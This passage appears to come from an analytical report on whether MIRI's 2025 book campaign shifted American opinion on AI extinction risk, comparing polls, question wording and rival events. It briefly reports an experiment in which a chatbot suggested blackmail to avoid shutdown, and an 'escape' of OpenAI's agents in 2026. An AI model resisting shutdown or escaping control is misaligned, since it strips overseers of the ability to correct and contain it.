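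This poll cannot show whether opinion changed, because nobody had asked its questions before. The 64% result in early October is equally consistent with a jump from 55% in August and with no change at all. The book is also very unlikely to have affected the result much. If two million American adults had heard the full argument, which is a generous assumption, the sample of 2,000 would have included about 15 of them. Removing all 15 would change the result by less than a point.

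Repeating the questions now would measure change since the book's release, but it could not separate the effect of the later interviews and reviews from that of the OpenAI incident of summer 2026 or other events. Based on Bryson Gillette's stated margin of error of 2.2 points, two polls of 2,000 people could detect a shift of a little over three points. Accounting for weighting, the shift would have to be somewhat larger.

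The institute wrote that this was, to its knowledge, the first large public survey specifically about Americans' attitudes to developing AGI and superintelligence. But the AIMS supplement had asked a national sample about banning smarter-than-human AI two years earlier. The institute's claim is true only if "large" excludes a sample of 1,099, or if "specifically" means that the whole questionnaire was about such systems. Bryson Gillette went further than AIMS by defining AGI and superintelligence and separating "never" from "not until safe". That distinction is probably the poll's most useful contribution, because a campaign like MIRI's might move people from one answer to the other without changing their combined total.

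### The polls of September 2026

Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported the much-repeated 68% figure on 10 September 2026, before Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar formally unveiled their bill on 23 September. The bill would ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

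The 68% therefore measures support for a package. Someone who likes the pause but has no view on superintelligence can support the bill, and so can someone who mainly wants safety rules. The sponsors had not yet unveiled the bill, so respondents can only have judged a description of it. The poll also sampled voters, while the earlier polls covered all adults. Voters are older on average, and older people were more in favor of holding AI back in both the Rethink Priorities and Bryson Gillette polls, so a sample of voters should give a higher figure even if nobody has changed their mind.

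CBS News published its September poll eight days later. Most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, a fear fairly close to the one MIRI tried to spread. Americans still preferred slowing AI development to stopping it.

The CBS finding and the 68% can both be true, though they seem to conflict. "AI development" includes better medical software and chatbots, and people may want those to arrive slowly but want nobody to build a superintelligence at all. MIRI's proposed agreement takes roughly that position, so a headline about "stopping AI" does not measure support for the agreement.

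A third poll asked only about the speed of AI development. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of adults told the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the pace was about right, and 8% that it was too slow. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 49% had said too fast. The 15-point increase looks like a large shift in opinion, but it doesn't by itself show that the campaign caused any of it.

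Most of the increase disappears once "not sure" answers are excluded. In 2023, 19% said they weren't sure about the pace. The three AP-NORC answers add up to 99%, so almost nobody in that poll was undecided, probably because it did not offer that option. Among people who gave an opinion, "too fast" rose from about 60% in 2023 to about 65% in 2026. Because the polls came from different pollsters and used different questions and samples, a five-point difference is weak evidence that opinion changed.

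### What the wording does to the figure

The questions about a ban or a pause look like this side by side:

| Date | Poll | What people supported | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | A six-month pause on some AI development, in three versions | 58–61% |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | A similar pause, with a neutral option and a weaker mention of the letter | 51% |
| May–July 2023 | AIMS supplement | A six-month pause, in YouGov's words | 69% |
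| May–July 2023 | AIMS supplement | A ban on developing AI smarter than humans | 63% of those with an opinion |
| May–July 2023 | AIMS supplement | A global ban on data centres able to train such AI | 64% of those with an opinion |
| September–October 2025 | Bryson Gillette | No superhuman AI until proven safe, or ever | 64% |
| September–October 2025 | Bryson Gillette | No superhuman AI, ever | 30% |
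| September–October 2025 | Bryson Gillette | An immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | 64% |
| September–October 2025 | Bryson Gillette | Slow, heavily regulated development | 73% |
| September 2026 | Poll of voters in Common Dreams | A bill combining a pause with a ban on superintelligence | 68% |

The three 2023 figures for support for a pause range from 51% to 69%, within about four months. That 18-point range is wider than the gap between any of them and the 2026 figure of 68%. A campaigner could report a 17-point gain by starting from the 51% figure, but starting from the 69% figure would give a one-point loss.

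The condition "until proven safe" has the largest effect in the table, where 30% want superhuman AI never to exist and 64% would at least wait. People who want to use AI against disease can accept the condition and lose only time. Opponents can accept it too if they are confident that the companies will succeed. The word "ban" alone leaves unclear whether such a condition applies, so some of the 63% in the AIMS supplement may have meant a temporary ban and others a permanent one.

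Supplying arguments made little difference in the one test that tried it. YouGov asked three versions of its question, one citing the signatories' fears and another the critics' hopes, and the results differed by at most three points. It seems more likely that a single sentence is too little to change an answer than that most people already had a leaning, since a whole article can change people's views in an experiment.

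A neutral option has a clearer effect. A fifth of respondents in the Rethink Priorities poll chose it, and without it many would have had to pick a side or say they didn't know. Campaigners tend to prefer questions without a neutral option, which produce larger majorities. On a subject most people have never thought about, the neutral share is arguably one of the more informative numbers in a poll, and a fall in it would suggest that the argument was reaching people.

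The YouGov and AIMS questions of 2023 did not mention rival countries, although competition with them is usually the first argument against a ban. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he says it would give China an advantage. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 59% called competing with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI and 66% called extinction a good reason not to, so many people must have accepted both. Adding "even if China continues" to a ban question would therefore probably lower support, while adding "if China agrees to do the same" would bring the question much closer to MIRI's proposal. Competition may matter less to the public than politicians assume, however. Slightly fewer than half of adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was highly important for the government to compete with China, while about eight in ten said so of keeping AI under human control.

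Respondents also have different ideas about the technology. The typical respondent in the AIMS supplement guessed that artificial general intelligence would arrive in two years, and that human-level AI and superintelligence would both arrive in five, whereas specialists would expect superintelligence to come last. Some of those who agreed to ban AI "smarter than humans" probably had in mind a better chatbot.

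Settling whether the campaign changed support for a ban would require a poll question that names and defines superintelligence, says the ban would be international, and separates a permanent ban from a conditional one. The same pollster would need to have asked it of similar samples in April and December 2025. Of the polls here, only the AIMS supplement could come close to that, if the institute did repeat it late in the year.

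### Polls of a website's readers

In September 2025, the month the book came out, the science news site Live Science polled its readers. Reader polls like this can't measure national opinion, however many people take part.

National pollsters try to find a sample that resembles the country, while a poll on a science website includes only visitors who come across it and care enough to vote. People without an opinion mostly scroll past. The site usually can't weight the answers because it doesn't know the voters' ages, education or politics, and some voters will live outside the United States.

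Suppose 1,000 ordinary readers answer an online poll and split evenly on whether to stop the development of superintelligence. Someone then posts the link on a forum for supporters of a ban, and 500 of them vote to stop. The poll now shows 67% in favour, though none of the original readers has changed their mind. People might trust that result because it is similar to the national figures in the table. If the 500 extra votes had come from a forum for opponents of a ban, the poll would have shown 33%.

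The difference between a readers' poll and an opt-in panel is partly one of degree. But panel members usually don't know a survey's subject before they start, and the pollster chooses whom to invite and weights the answers, while a readers' poll has none of these safeguards. They reduce the bias but don't remove it, as the nine-point gap between Prolific and the Ipsos panels shows.

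## What MIRI and its critics say the campaign achieved

MIRI's staff and critics disagree less about the campaign's effect than one might expect. In early December 2025 MIRI said it was too soon to be sure what the book had achieved. Three weeks later the head of another AI safety organisation wrote that it had done less to change public perception of AI risk than the scenario *AI 2027*, and a MIRI employee agreed that this was true so far. Neither cited any measurement of public opinion. These judgements were based on what people in AI safety saw and heard around them, and some of those people had an interest in the answer.

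### MIRI's assessment in December 2025

On 1 December, in a post asking supporters for $6 million, MIRI wrote that it "seems early to confidently assess the book's impact" but that it saw promising signs. It thought news coverage now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence. Staff also said that the strangers and friends they talked to were generally much more aware of the issue and took it more seriously. Talks with policymakers felt more productive than a year earlier, and various members of Congress had told MIRI that the book had a valuable effect on their thinking.

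MIRI described its end goal as a world where people understand the situation and respond adequately, and it didn't treat any of these results as that goal. It said it was not yet clear how far the politicians' interest would lead to action. MIRI's objective in its 2024 strategy was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and by the end of 2025 none had come close to doing so.

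MIRI sounded surer elsewhere that month. MIRI (2025) wrote in its 2 December newsletter that "the mission is going well" and that the September launch "was a success". In a notice advertising communications jobs, it said doors had "cracked open" and referred to "newly receptive audiences". These claims don't contradict the cautious one, because a launch can succeed without moving public opinion. But MIRI also asked for donations in the newsletter, and a donor who read only that would have got a more optimistic account than one who read the longer post.

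The remark about strangers and friends is the most direct evidence about the general public, but it is weak. Friends of MIRI's staff know what MIRI does, and many would have heard about the book from them. A stranger who learns at a party that someone works on preventing human extinction may say out of politeness that they have been worried about that too. Staff also meet strangers at readings and protests, where nearly everyone has come because of the subject.

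MIRI's impression could still be right, since YouGov's polls showed Americans growing more worried about extinction in the first half of 2025. MIRI gave no starting date for its comparison, so staff who thought people had become more serious over the year may have noticed a real change, most of which came before the book went on sale. Polls with identically worded questions about awareness in April and December 2025 would count against MIRI's impression if they showed no rise.

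Insiders are much better placed to judge the effect on politicians, since a poll of 1,000 adults will almost never include a member of Congress. Most of MIRI's contact with officials went through Soares, the governance researchers and chief executive Malo Bourgon. They would notice if officials stopped asking what superintelligence is and started asking how to monitor chips. But politicians often tell visitors that their work is valuable, which commits them to nothing. MIRI did not say which members had praised the book, or how many.

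Public acts are better evidence than private praise. In its March newsletter, MIRI (2026) reported that Representative Brad Sherman had held up a copy of the book at a congressional hearing in January. Sherman also referred to the book when he announced legislation meant to keep AI controllable. But he is one of 435 representatives, and he may have held these views before reading it. A fairer test would compare the members MIRI met with similar colleagues it did not meet. If both groups were equally likely to back such bills, the private praise would be weak evidence of MIRI's influence.

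### The comparison with *AI 2027*

The sharpest doubts about the book's reach appeared on 23 and 24 December on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. A would-be donor had started a thread there called *Why does Eliezer make abrasive public comments?*, because MIRI was raising money for communications and the donor found some of Yudkowsky's remarks off-putting. When the donor recommended the book, people's opinions of Yudkowsky affected how willing they were to read it. Yudkowsky replied that being very polite had not worked, that being less polite might not work either, and that MIRI's main plan was for other people to speak to such audiences.

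Buck Shlegeris, commenting under the name Buck, said he would not recommend giving money to MIRI. He is the chief executive of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. According to his Redwood Research staff page, *Buck Shlegeris*, he worked at MIRI before joining Redwood in 2021.

Shlegeris wrote that the book didn't seem to him to have had much effect on public perception of AI risk compared with things like *AI 2027*. He had always seen serious disadvantages in Yudkowsky becoming more influential within AI safety, but had thought promoting the book was worth it because MIRI had some chance of getting a great deal of attention. Now that the book had done less well than it plausibly might have, he thought the disadvantages mattered more.

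A MIRI employee who replied agreed that *AI 2027* had had more visible impact than the book so far, but was more optimistic about the book's future. This was because the employee liked the book more than Shlegeris did and was following its continuing sales, readership and use in university courses.

That concession is stronger evidence than the criticism because it came from someone with an incentive to claim the opposite. But both people work in AI safety and were describing the impact they could see. *AI 2027* makes dated forecasts that people in the field enjoy arguing about, so both probably came across it more often than the book. Neither would have known about someone who was shaken by hearing Soares on Fox News but never wrote about it online.

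Shlegeris said that he wasn't confident, that he had discussed the question for only a few hours, and that he wouldn't have raised it publicly if Yudkowsky's behaviour had not recently angered him. He also rejects MIRI's policy. In his September review of the book, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he said that he was not persuaded of its thesis and that more incremental measures seemed much more promising. Redwood and MIRI probably also compete for some of the same donors.

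On the other hand, Shlegeris had wanted people to read the book. In his review he called its first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience, and he recommended it to lay readers despite his objections. He also admitted he was not very good at predicting how such readers would respond, which is a reason for caution about his later judgement too.

Pollsters could test his comparison by asking a national sample where they first heard that AI might wipe out humanity, although many people would not remember. The employee's forecast is easier to check, because sales and university courses can be counted. The authors and their publisher can see the sales figures. MIRI's updates of March and June 2026 listed new translations, seven of them by June, but gave no totals for sales or courses.

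The book could also have had an effect that neither of them would have noticed. A reader who commented on Shlegeris's review predicted that the book would increase demand for books, articles and interviews by people who disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares, much as the reader thought Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had done. If so, other authors would get credit for some of its influence.

### How MIRI tells a success from a failure

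MIRI also published its appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose members care a great deal about how much good a donation does. One reader asked for a list of what MIRI had produced in recent years and what it had cost. A MIRI employee, apparently Duncan Sabien, replied that MIRI wants the freedom to try many odd things, each with a small chance of working, without fully justifying each one. The employee said that donors who accept many failures for "the occasional home run" should give to MIRI, and that those who want to buy a specific, known product should give it less.

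The reader then asked which projects had been major successes, and how MIRI could tell that they had met their goals and that the goals were worth meeting. The employee, stressing that this was a personal opinion and not MIRI's position, said that the book "feels like a slam dunk". The employee said the same of MIRI's earlier theoretical research on agents, many of whose ideas other AI researchers had taken up. The employee thought an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been worth trying, though it had produced essentially nothing.

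The employee gave no reason for the verdict on the book. Outsiders could at least judge the agent research by whether other researchers use its ideas. A similar test for the book might be whether people who don't already support MIRI repeat its arguments, but the employee did not offer that or any other measure.

The employee did say that MIRI's staff seem pretty well calibrated about their projects, so that those they give a 30% chance of working succeed about 30% of the time. Donors could check this if MIRI published its forecasts, along with definitions of success written beforehand. For the book, the closest thing to such a forecast is the pair of pre-order benchmarks that Soares relayed in May 2025, which were for reaching the bestseller list.

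MIRI's progress is hard to measure because the outcome it cares about, an international agreement, could take years, and every earlier sign of progress is an imperfect substitute. But MIRI wrote in its fundraiser post that it still needed "someone to assess and measure the effectiveness" of its communications and arguments, so apparently nobody had that job during the campaign. MIRI could have put a question on a national poll before and after the campaign, probably for a few thousand dollars, and would have learned more from the results than from everything its staff heard from strangers.

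Before its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI said it did not know how many past funders would support its communications and governance work, or how many new donors would come forward. It had hoped for $4.4 million from donors and received just over $1.8 million, plus all of a $1.6 million matching grant. In *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI estimated that about 350 people had given. Of those, 195 were new donors, who provided 38% of the money.

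The campaign could have changed many people's beliefs even if few listeners were willing to donate to a small nonprofit. MIRI gained only 195 new donors after interviews that drew millions of views, and some of them may have followed Yudkowsky for years. Early in 2026, a single donor gave $2.9 million to complete the fundraising target, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. These gifts solved MIRI's money problem, but they are evidence of what two wealthy people thought, not of public opinion.

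### MIRI's updates during 2026

In March MIRI wrote that the book "continues to send ripples" through the American media, citing its places on best-of-the-year lists, interviews on channels such as the BBC and ABC, and Sherman's gesture at the hearing. It also told supporters that without their help the book might never have made the *New York Times* list. MIRI's communications team had grown from five people to 13 and planned a series of "content experiments" to raise awareness.

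MIRI's June update, *Announcing* (2026), mentioned the survey at Soares's Harvard talk. The survey was the only before-and-after measurement in either newsletter, and it had no comparison group. The update's main news was AI StopWatch, a daily service covering jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI hoped that people not yet aware of the extinction risk would be more willing to consider its long-term warnings after reading its opinions on other subjects. MIRI evidently thought there was still a large audience that the book's blunt message had not won over.

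Senator Bernie Sanders, MIRI's most prominent ally in the Senate, did not describe a change in Congress either. Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers had briefed him on superintelligence early in the year, and on 30 April he hosted a livestream about the existential threat from AI. He said there had been "no serious discussion" of it, though he thought more and more people were becoming sensitive to the issue. This fits MIRI's account of productive meetings with particular politicians, but suggests that their interest had not spread far.

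By autumn 2026 MIRI was announcing that "the global conversation on AI has begun". That is hard to reconcile with its December 2025 newsletter, in which it credited the book with "wide-reaching public discussion", though MIRI may have meant only that the discussion had become much bigger. In another post that autumn, it wrote that the policy world had learned of the danger "only recently", after more than two decades of warnings from MIRI.

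An outside commentator saw the change as more gradual, writing in *AI #185*, a weekly round-up from September, that people had already begun to admit they thought AI might well kill everyone. In this account, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with a public warning then turned the trend into an "avalanche". If that is right, some of the fear of looking silly that Bensinger had described in May 2025 had worn off before Coxon spoke. The campaign may have helped by putting the claim on a bestseller list and giving people a respectable way to bring it up. But MIRI's announcement that the conversation had begun opened with Coxon's resignation, the calls for a slowdown from AI company heads and employees, and the summer's rogue AI incidents, rather than its book.

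## Separating MIRI's effect from other events and groups

A change in the polls can be credited to MIRI only if other causes are ruled out. Several other groups were spreading much the same warning that year, and the news kept giving people new reasons to fear AI. MIRI may also have contributed to what some of those groups achieved. Nobody appears to have published a study that separates these influences, so it is easier to refute a claim of credit than to confirm one.

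### The poll of 23–27 October 2025

The timing of the Yahoo/YouGov survey makes it one of the easiest results to credit to the book. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* covered the survey under a headline saying that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day.

The headline's 53% comes from results published by YouGov (2025), in which 1,770 adults rated how likely each of five predictions about AI was to "come true at some point in the future". For the prediction "AI will destroy humanity", 20% answered very likely and 34% somewhat likely, which makes 53% after rounding, and 47% answered unlikely. The margin of error is 3.1 points, so the true share who consider it likely could be anywhere from about 50% to 56%.

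YouGov did not offer a "not sure" answer, so everyone had to pick a side. On the previous question, which asked whether AI's effect on humanity would be mostly positive or mostly negative, 13% said they weren't sure. If 13% had also answered "not sure" to this question, and the rest had split in the same proportions, the 53% would have been about 46%.

The answers were also inconsistent. Only 47% expected AI's effect on humanity to be mostly negative, so at least one person in twenty thought AI would probably destroy humanity without expecting its effect to be mostly negative. At least 24% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence and also likely that it would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. Many people were probably expressing a general dislike of AI, after a series of questions that included whether they could ever fall in love with a chatbot.

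Without an earlier poll, there is no measured change to credit to anyone. Even if YouGov had asked in August and found a lower figure, there would have been another strong explanation for the rise besides the book. On 22 October, the day before the interviews began, the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition. Nolan (2025) covered it for Fortune that morning in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*. The Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* also covered it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The book was still in the news too. Whoopi Goldberg had recommended it on *The View*, a daytime talk show, as MIRI (2025) announced on social media on 15 October. A respondent who was thinking about AI and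 extinction that week could have got the idea from the book, the statement, or neither.

### What happened between the polls

The Statement was one event among many. The right-hand column of the table below lists the main polls conducted after each event and before the next. The table starts in April because concern about extinction had already risen by June 2025 (YouGov, 2025).

| Date | Event | Polls before the next event |
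|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Publication of *AI 2027* | Quinnipiac's first reading on daily life |
| Mid-May 2025 | MIRI's announcement of the book | YouGov, 27–30 June: 43% concerned about extinction |
| Summer 2025 | Meta's new superintelligence lab | None |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's release of GPT-5 | YouGov, 14–16 August: likely causes of extinction |
| 16 September 2025 | American release of the book | None |
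| End of September 2025 | California's new AI safety law | Bryson Gillette, 29 September–5 October; Trippenbach and colleagues, 20–21 October |
| 22 October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | YouGov for Yahoo, 23–27 October; Existential Risk Observatory, December; YouGov, January 2026 |
| 9 February 2026 | The Future of Life Institute's national campaign for AI regulation | Annenberg's first wave, 17 February–20 March |
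| 4 March 2026 | A coalition's "pro-human" AI principles | Quinnipiac's second reading; YouGov, 31 March–2 April: 45% concerned about extinction |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview | CBS News, May; The Argument, around 1 June |
| Summer 2026 | The escape of OpenAI's AI agents; disputes over data centres | Annenberg's second wave, 16 June–19 July |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic; the Sanders–Casar bill | Several national polls on whether AI could destroy humanity |

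Some of these boundaries are imprecise. Annenberg's first wave was still running when the coalition released its principles, and the data-centre disputes lasted for much of the year.

*AI 2027* fits the timing of the polls better than the book does. It came out between YouGov's March poll, in which 37% were concerned about extinction, and its June poll, in which 43% were. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published it with four co-authors. In the scenario, a fictional American company races a Chinese rival and uses AI to speed up its own AI research until its systems far exceed human ability. Readers choose between two endings, and in the one where the race continues, AI wipes out humanity.

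But the timing is the only evidence for crediting the forecast. The objections to crediting the book's announcement also apply here. A long online forecast is unlikely to have persuaded 16 million adults in under three months, and other worries about AI rose by about as much.

Meta's lab is a different sort of confounder because it affected what people thought "superintelligence" meant. Even some people who signed the Statement had Meta's sort of product in mind. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with it, asked whether AI needed to imitate humans, "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising, and said this was what big technology companies meant by "superintelligence". Someone who shares that view could tell a pollster that nobody should build superintelligence without accepting any part of MIRI's argument.

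Plenty of other AI news had nothing to do with extinction. In its newsletter that autumn, the Center for AI Safety noted that OpenAI's video app, Sora, had briefly been the app store's most downloaded app, and that billboards for "Replacement AI" were drawing attention in San Francisco. California's governor signed one law requiring AI companies to be open about their safety procedures and another on chatbots and suicide. Parents worried about chatbots and suicide might have answered almost any general question about AI more pessimistically.

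By spring 2026, the confounders included large, organised campaigns. The Future of Life Institute described its February effort as a multimillion-dollar, nationwide push for AI safety rules. YouGov's most recent national poll on extinction came seven weeks later, so the institute's campaign may have contributed to any rise the poll recorded.

Quinnipiac's 11-point rise in the share expecting AI to do more harm than good is the hardest result to attribute, because the two polls were almost a year apart and most of the events in the table happened between them. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) mentioned the rise alongside the $650 billion that four technology companies planned to spend that year, mostly on AI. In the same month, YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026) asked about limits on the military's use of AI tools.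 MIRI's campaign may have caused some of the rise, but so may events involving the Pentagon.

Confounders can also hide an effect. When the Statement came out, Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* noted how far it was from the White House's position. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI, and David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. (The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement, also funds Transformer's publisher, as the article disclosed.) Such comments may have made Republicans who trusted the president less worried while others became more worried. If the book had raised concern among conservatives by three points and the White House had lowered it by three, the polls would show no change.

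### Other groups with the same warning

Other organisations were also taking this message to the public. PauseAI was campaigning for a treaty, and the Center for AI Safety had published a one-sentence statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". ControlAI, a British nonprofit, was sponsoring videos on popular YouTube channels.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) gives audience figures for some of this work. ControlAI's own videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One video it paid another YouTube channel to make in 2025 got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary on the dangers of superhuman AI, had 5.8 million views by April 2026. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel called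 Species, said one of his videos had reached 10 million views. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down, and it did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder".

View counts have the same faults here as for MIRI's interviews, which MIRI said had millions of views in total. They still show that MIRI's share of the audience was not overwhelming, and one YouTuber's video may have drawn as many views as all the authors' interviews combined. The Future of Life Institute has also funded 30 media projects on AI safety since 2025 and, according to the application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month on them.

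Hank Green's audience shows why it makes little sense to sort people by which organisation reached them. ControlAI sponsored an episode of *SciShow*, which Green hosts, and he also interviewed one of the book's authors on his personal channel, without a sponsor. A viewer who follows both would have heard the warning twice from the same trusted presenter. Green told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", so the viewer may also have picked up his doubts.

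Opponents of these groups have credited them with turning people against AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings. But he had just launched an AI super PAC, a committee that raises and spends political money, so he had an incentive to blame activists rather than the industry's products. The Seismic Foundation, whose marketing specialists work on AI safety, had found that the public ranked extinction lowest among several worries about AI, after job losses and harm to human relationships. If so, most of the negative feeling was probably not about extinction.

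### Influence through other people's statements

Subtracting the effects of rival events from any change in opinion would isolate MIRI's effect only if those events were independent of MIRI. Some may not have been, because a campaign can change opinion by persuading people who then persuade others.

Steve Bannon is the best case to examine. Soares was a guest on his show, *War Room*, and the host introduced the book on air as "a must read for every person in this nation", according to a MIRI post on 20 September 2025. A month later, Bannon signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and his was one of the names journalists put in headlines. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in May 2026 he and more than 60 other allies of President Trump signed a letter urging the president to have AI systems vetted before release.

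Bannon was alarmed about AI before Soares came on his show, so his support for the Statement, and any effect it had on his listeners, may not be due to Soares. Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) described Bannon stoking fear of an AI apocalypse in June, three months before the book came out. He also had his own reasons to oppose AI. He had called Elon Musk and other technology billionaires the four horsemen of the apocalypse, he was competing with Musk for influence on the right, and he had described transhumanism, the use of technology to go beyond human limits, as blasphemy. According to Axios, by May 2026 he had also been warning about job losses for more than a year, so he would have started around the time MIRI announced the book, or earlier. He may have invited Soares on because he already agreed with him.

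The book could still have had a small effect, for instance by making Bannon more willing to sign something specifically about superintelligence. Suppose that, among 1,000 regular listeners, Soares's interview persuaded 20 directly and Bannon's signature persuaded another 100. Suppose also a one-in-ten chance that Bannon signed only because of the book. MIRI's expected effect would be the 20 plus a tenth of the 100, or 30 people. A researcher who excluded everything connected with the Statement would credit MIRI with 20, while one who attributed every change after the interview to MIRI would credit it with 120. How far each estimate is from the expected effect depends on the one-in-ten chance, which is invented here and which opinion polls can't measure.

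Shares of credit can add up to more than 100%. For example, a listener might have shrugged off Soares in September but changed her mind in October when she saw Bannon, Prince Harry and a retired admiral among the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's statement. If the signatories persuaded her only because she had already heard Soares, and she would have forgotten him without seeing them, both MIRI and the institute could truthfully say that she would not have changed her mind without them.

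The Statement probably didn't depend on the book. In 2023, long before MIRI wrote the book, the institute organised an open letter calling for a pause. The poll released with the Statement began 13 days after the book came out, and its long questionnaire would have taken time to write, so the institute was probably planning the poll before anyone could know how the book would do. The book may have helped slightly, by persuading a few people to sign or making journalists more interested.

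There are small signs of such help. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, wrote an endorsement that MIRI published on the day of the book's release, and five weeks later he was among the first names on the Statement. But he had signed the 2023 pause letter, so the book can't be what first worried him. The blogger thezvi opened *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* by using the book's title to restate the Statement's concern, but he follows the field closely and already agreed with the book's argument. Soares also supported the Statement, although he would have worded it differently. His support lent some of MIRI's standing to the institute's project, and a reader of the book might have signed because Soares did.

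The institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on the first evening, thezvi counted 32,214 a little later, and the total was almost 65,000 by the end of October. The Center for AI Safety wrote that the breadth of the signatories showed opinions were changing, and that the poll released with the Statement confirmed it. But the poll's questions were new, so it couldn't show a change. The signatures are better evidence, because some well-known signatories had never signed anything similar. However, the earlier letters had asked for different things, and the institute may simply have approached more people this time. Signing also didn't commit anyone to the book's view. Stuart Russell, a signatory, said the Statement was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while MIRI wants that kind of ban.

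### Designs that could isolate an effect

Researchers use several standard designs to show that an event changed opinion. The designs differ mainly in how they estimate what opinion would have been without the event.

To look for a **break in a time series**, a researcher extends the trend from before an event and checks whether later readings depart from it. This requires many readings of an identically worded question, perhaps a dozen on each side of the event, and no other event at the same time that could explain a change. YouGov's extinction question had four readings before the campaign and only one after it. The first four fell and then rose slightly, so there is no obvious trend to extend.

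The Existential Risk Observatory has a steadier series on awareness. It asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware. The question doesn't mention AI, so respondents can't simply agree with a suggestion. Otto's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. The December 2025 survey was the first after the book and the Statement.

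The last rise in awareness, of nine points, is probably real, at least among people on Prolific, where the Observatory recruits. With 300 people in each survey, its margin of error is about six points. But awareness had been rising before the campaign. At the pace of the year to April 2024, three points a year, it would have reached 20% by December 2025 anyway. That leaves four points that could be due to anything new, including the campaign. The margin of error on those four points is about 13, because extending a one-year trend for another 20 months magnifies the errors in both surveys that define it. Awareness could therefore be anywhere from nine points below the trend to 17 above it.

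*AI 2027*, Meta's lab and the Statement also appeared during those 20 months. Awareness reached 34% in the Observatory's next survey, later in 2026, so it rose ten points in the months after the campaign ended, about as much as in the 20 months before. Otto, who posts the results, doubts that any single figure from this rough method means much, and does not mention MIRI when explaining the latest rise.

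If something unexpected happens while a pollster is collecting answers, researchers can compare people interviewed just before the event with people interviewed just after it. Because the event was unexpected, nobody chose their interview date in response to it. The pollster has to be interviewing both before and after the event, and has to recruit people the same way throughout. Keen panel members also tend to answer first, so researchers must check that the two groups are similar.

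Trippenbach and colleagues finished their interviews the night before the Statement came out, and YouGov started its Yahoo survey the morning after. The timing was almost perfect for measuring the Statement's effect, but the answers can't be compared because one survey was about which messages move people to act and the other was about predictions about AI. Even if the questions had matched, 1,770 interviews in total would have been too few. A pollster needs about 1,550 on each side to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a five-point jump.

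The design works even less well for the book, because MIRI had announced the publication date four months earlier and few people would have finished the book within a day of its release. Comparing opinion on 15 and 17 September would have measured reactions to the launch publicity, which was only a small part of MIRI's campaign.

**Comparing people who did and didn't encounter the campaign.** A pollster can simply ask respondents whether they have heard of the book and compare the two groups' views on AI. Self-selection would bias this comparison, because many people who know of the book were worried about AI before they heard of it. Matching them with people of the same age, education and politics who haven't heard of the book would help, but it wouldn't account for how worried they already were unless a survey had measured that beforehand.

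A poll would also include very few people who had heard of the book. If 3% of Americans had, a sample of 1,000 would include about 30 of them, and the margin of error on their answers would be around 18 points. Some of the 30 would be wrong about having heard of it, because people often say they have heard of things that don't exist.

A panel survey interviews the same people before and after an event, so a researcher can see whose opinions changed. It can also measure the overall change more precisely. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and re-interviewed 1,241 of them (93%) in June and July. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%. The margin of error on that change was just under five points when Annenberg treated the two waves as separate samples, and about 3.6 points when it used only the changes in each person's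 own answers. Separate samples would need roughly 80% more respondents to match that precision.

The survey also easily detected a 12-point shift in four months on a question about data centres in people's own neighbourhoods. Over the same months, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the United States went from 42% to 39%, which is no clear change. People did not report having heard more about AI in general either. In the first wave 78% had heard at least a moderate amount, and in the second 76% had, even though Anthropic had restricted a model for its hacking ability in between. If the book had changed opinion about extinction as much as opinion about data centres changed, an ordinary poll would have found it.

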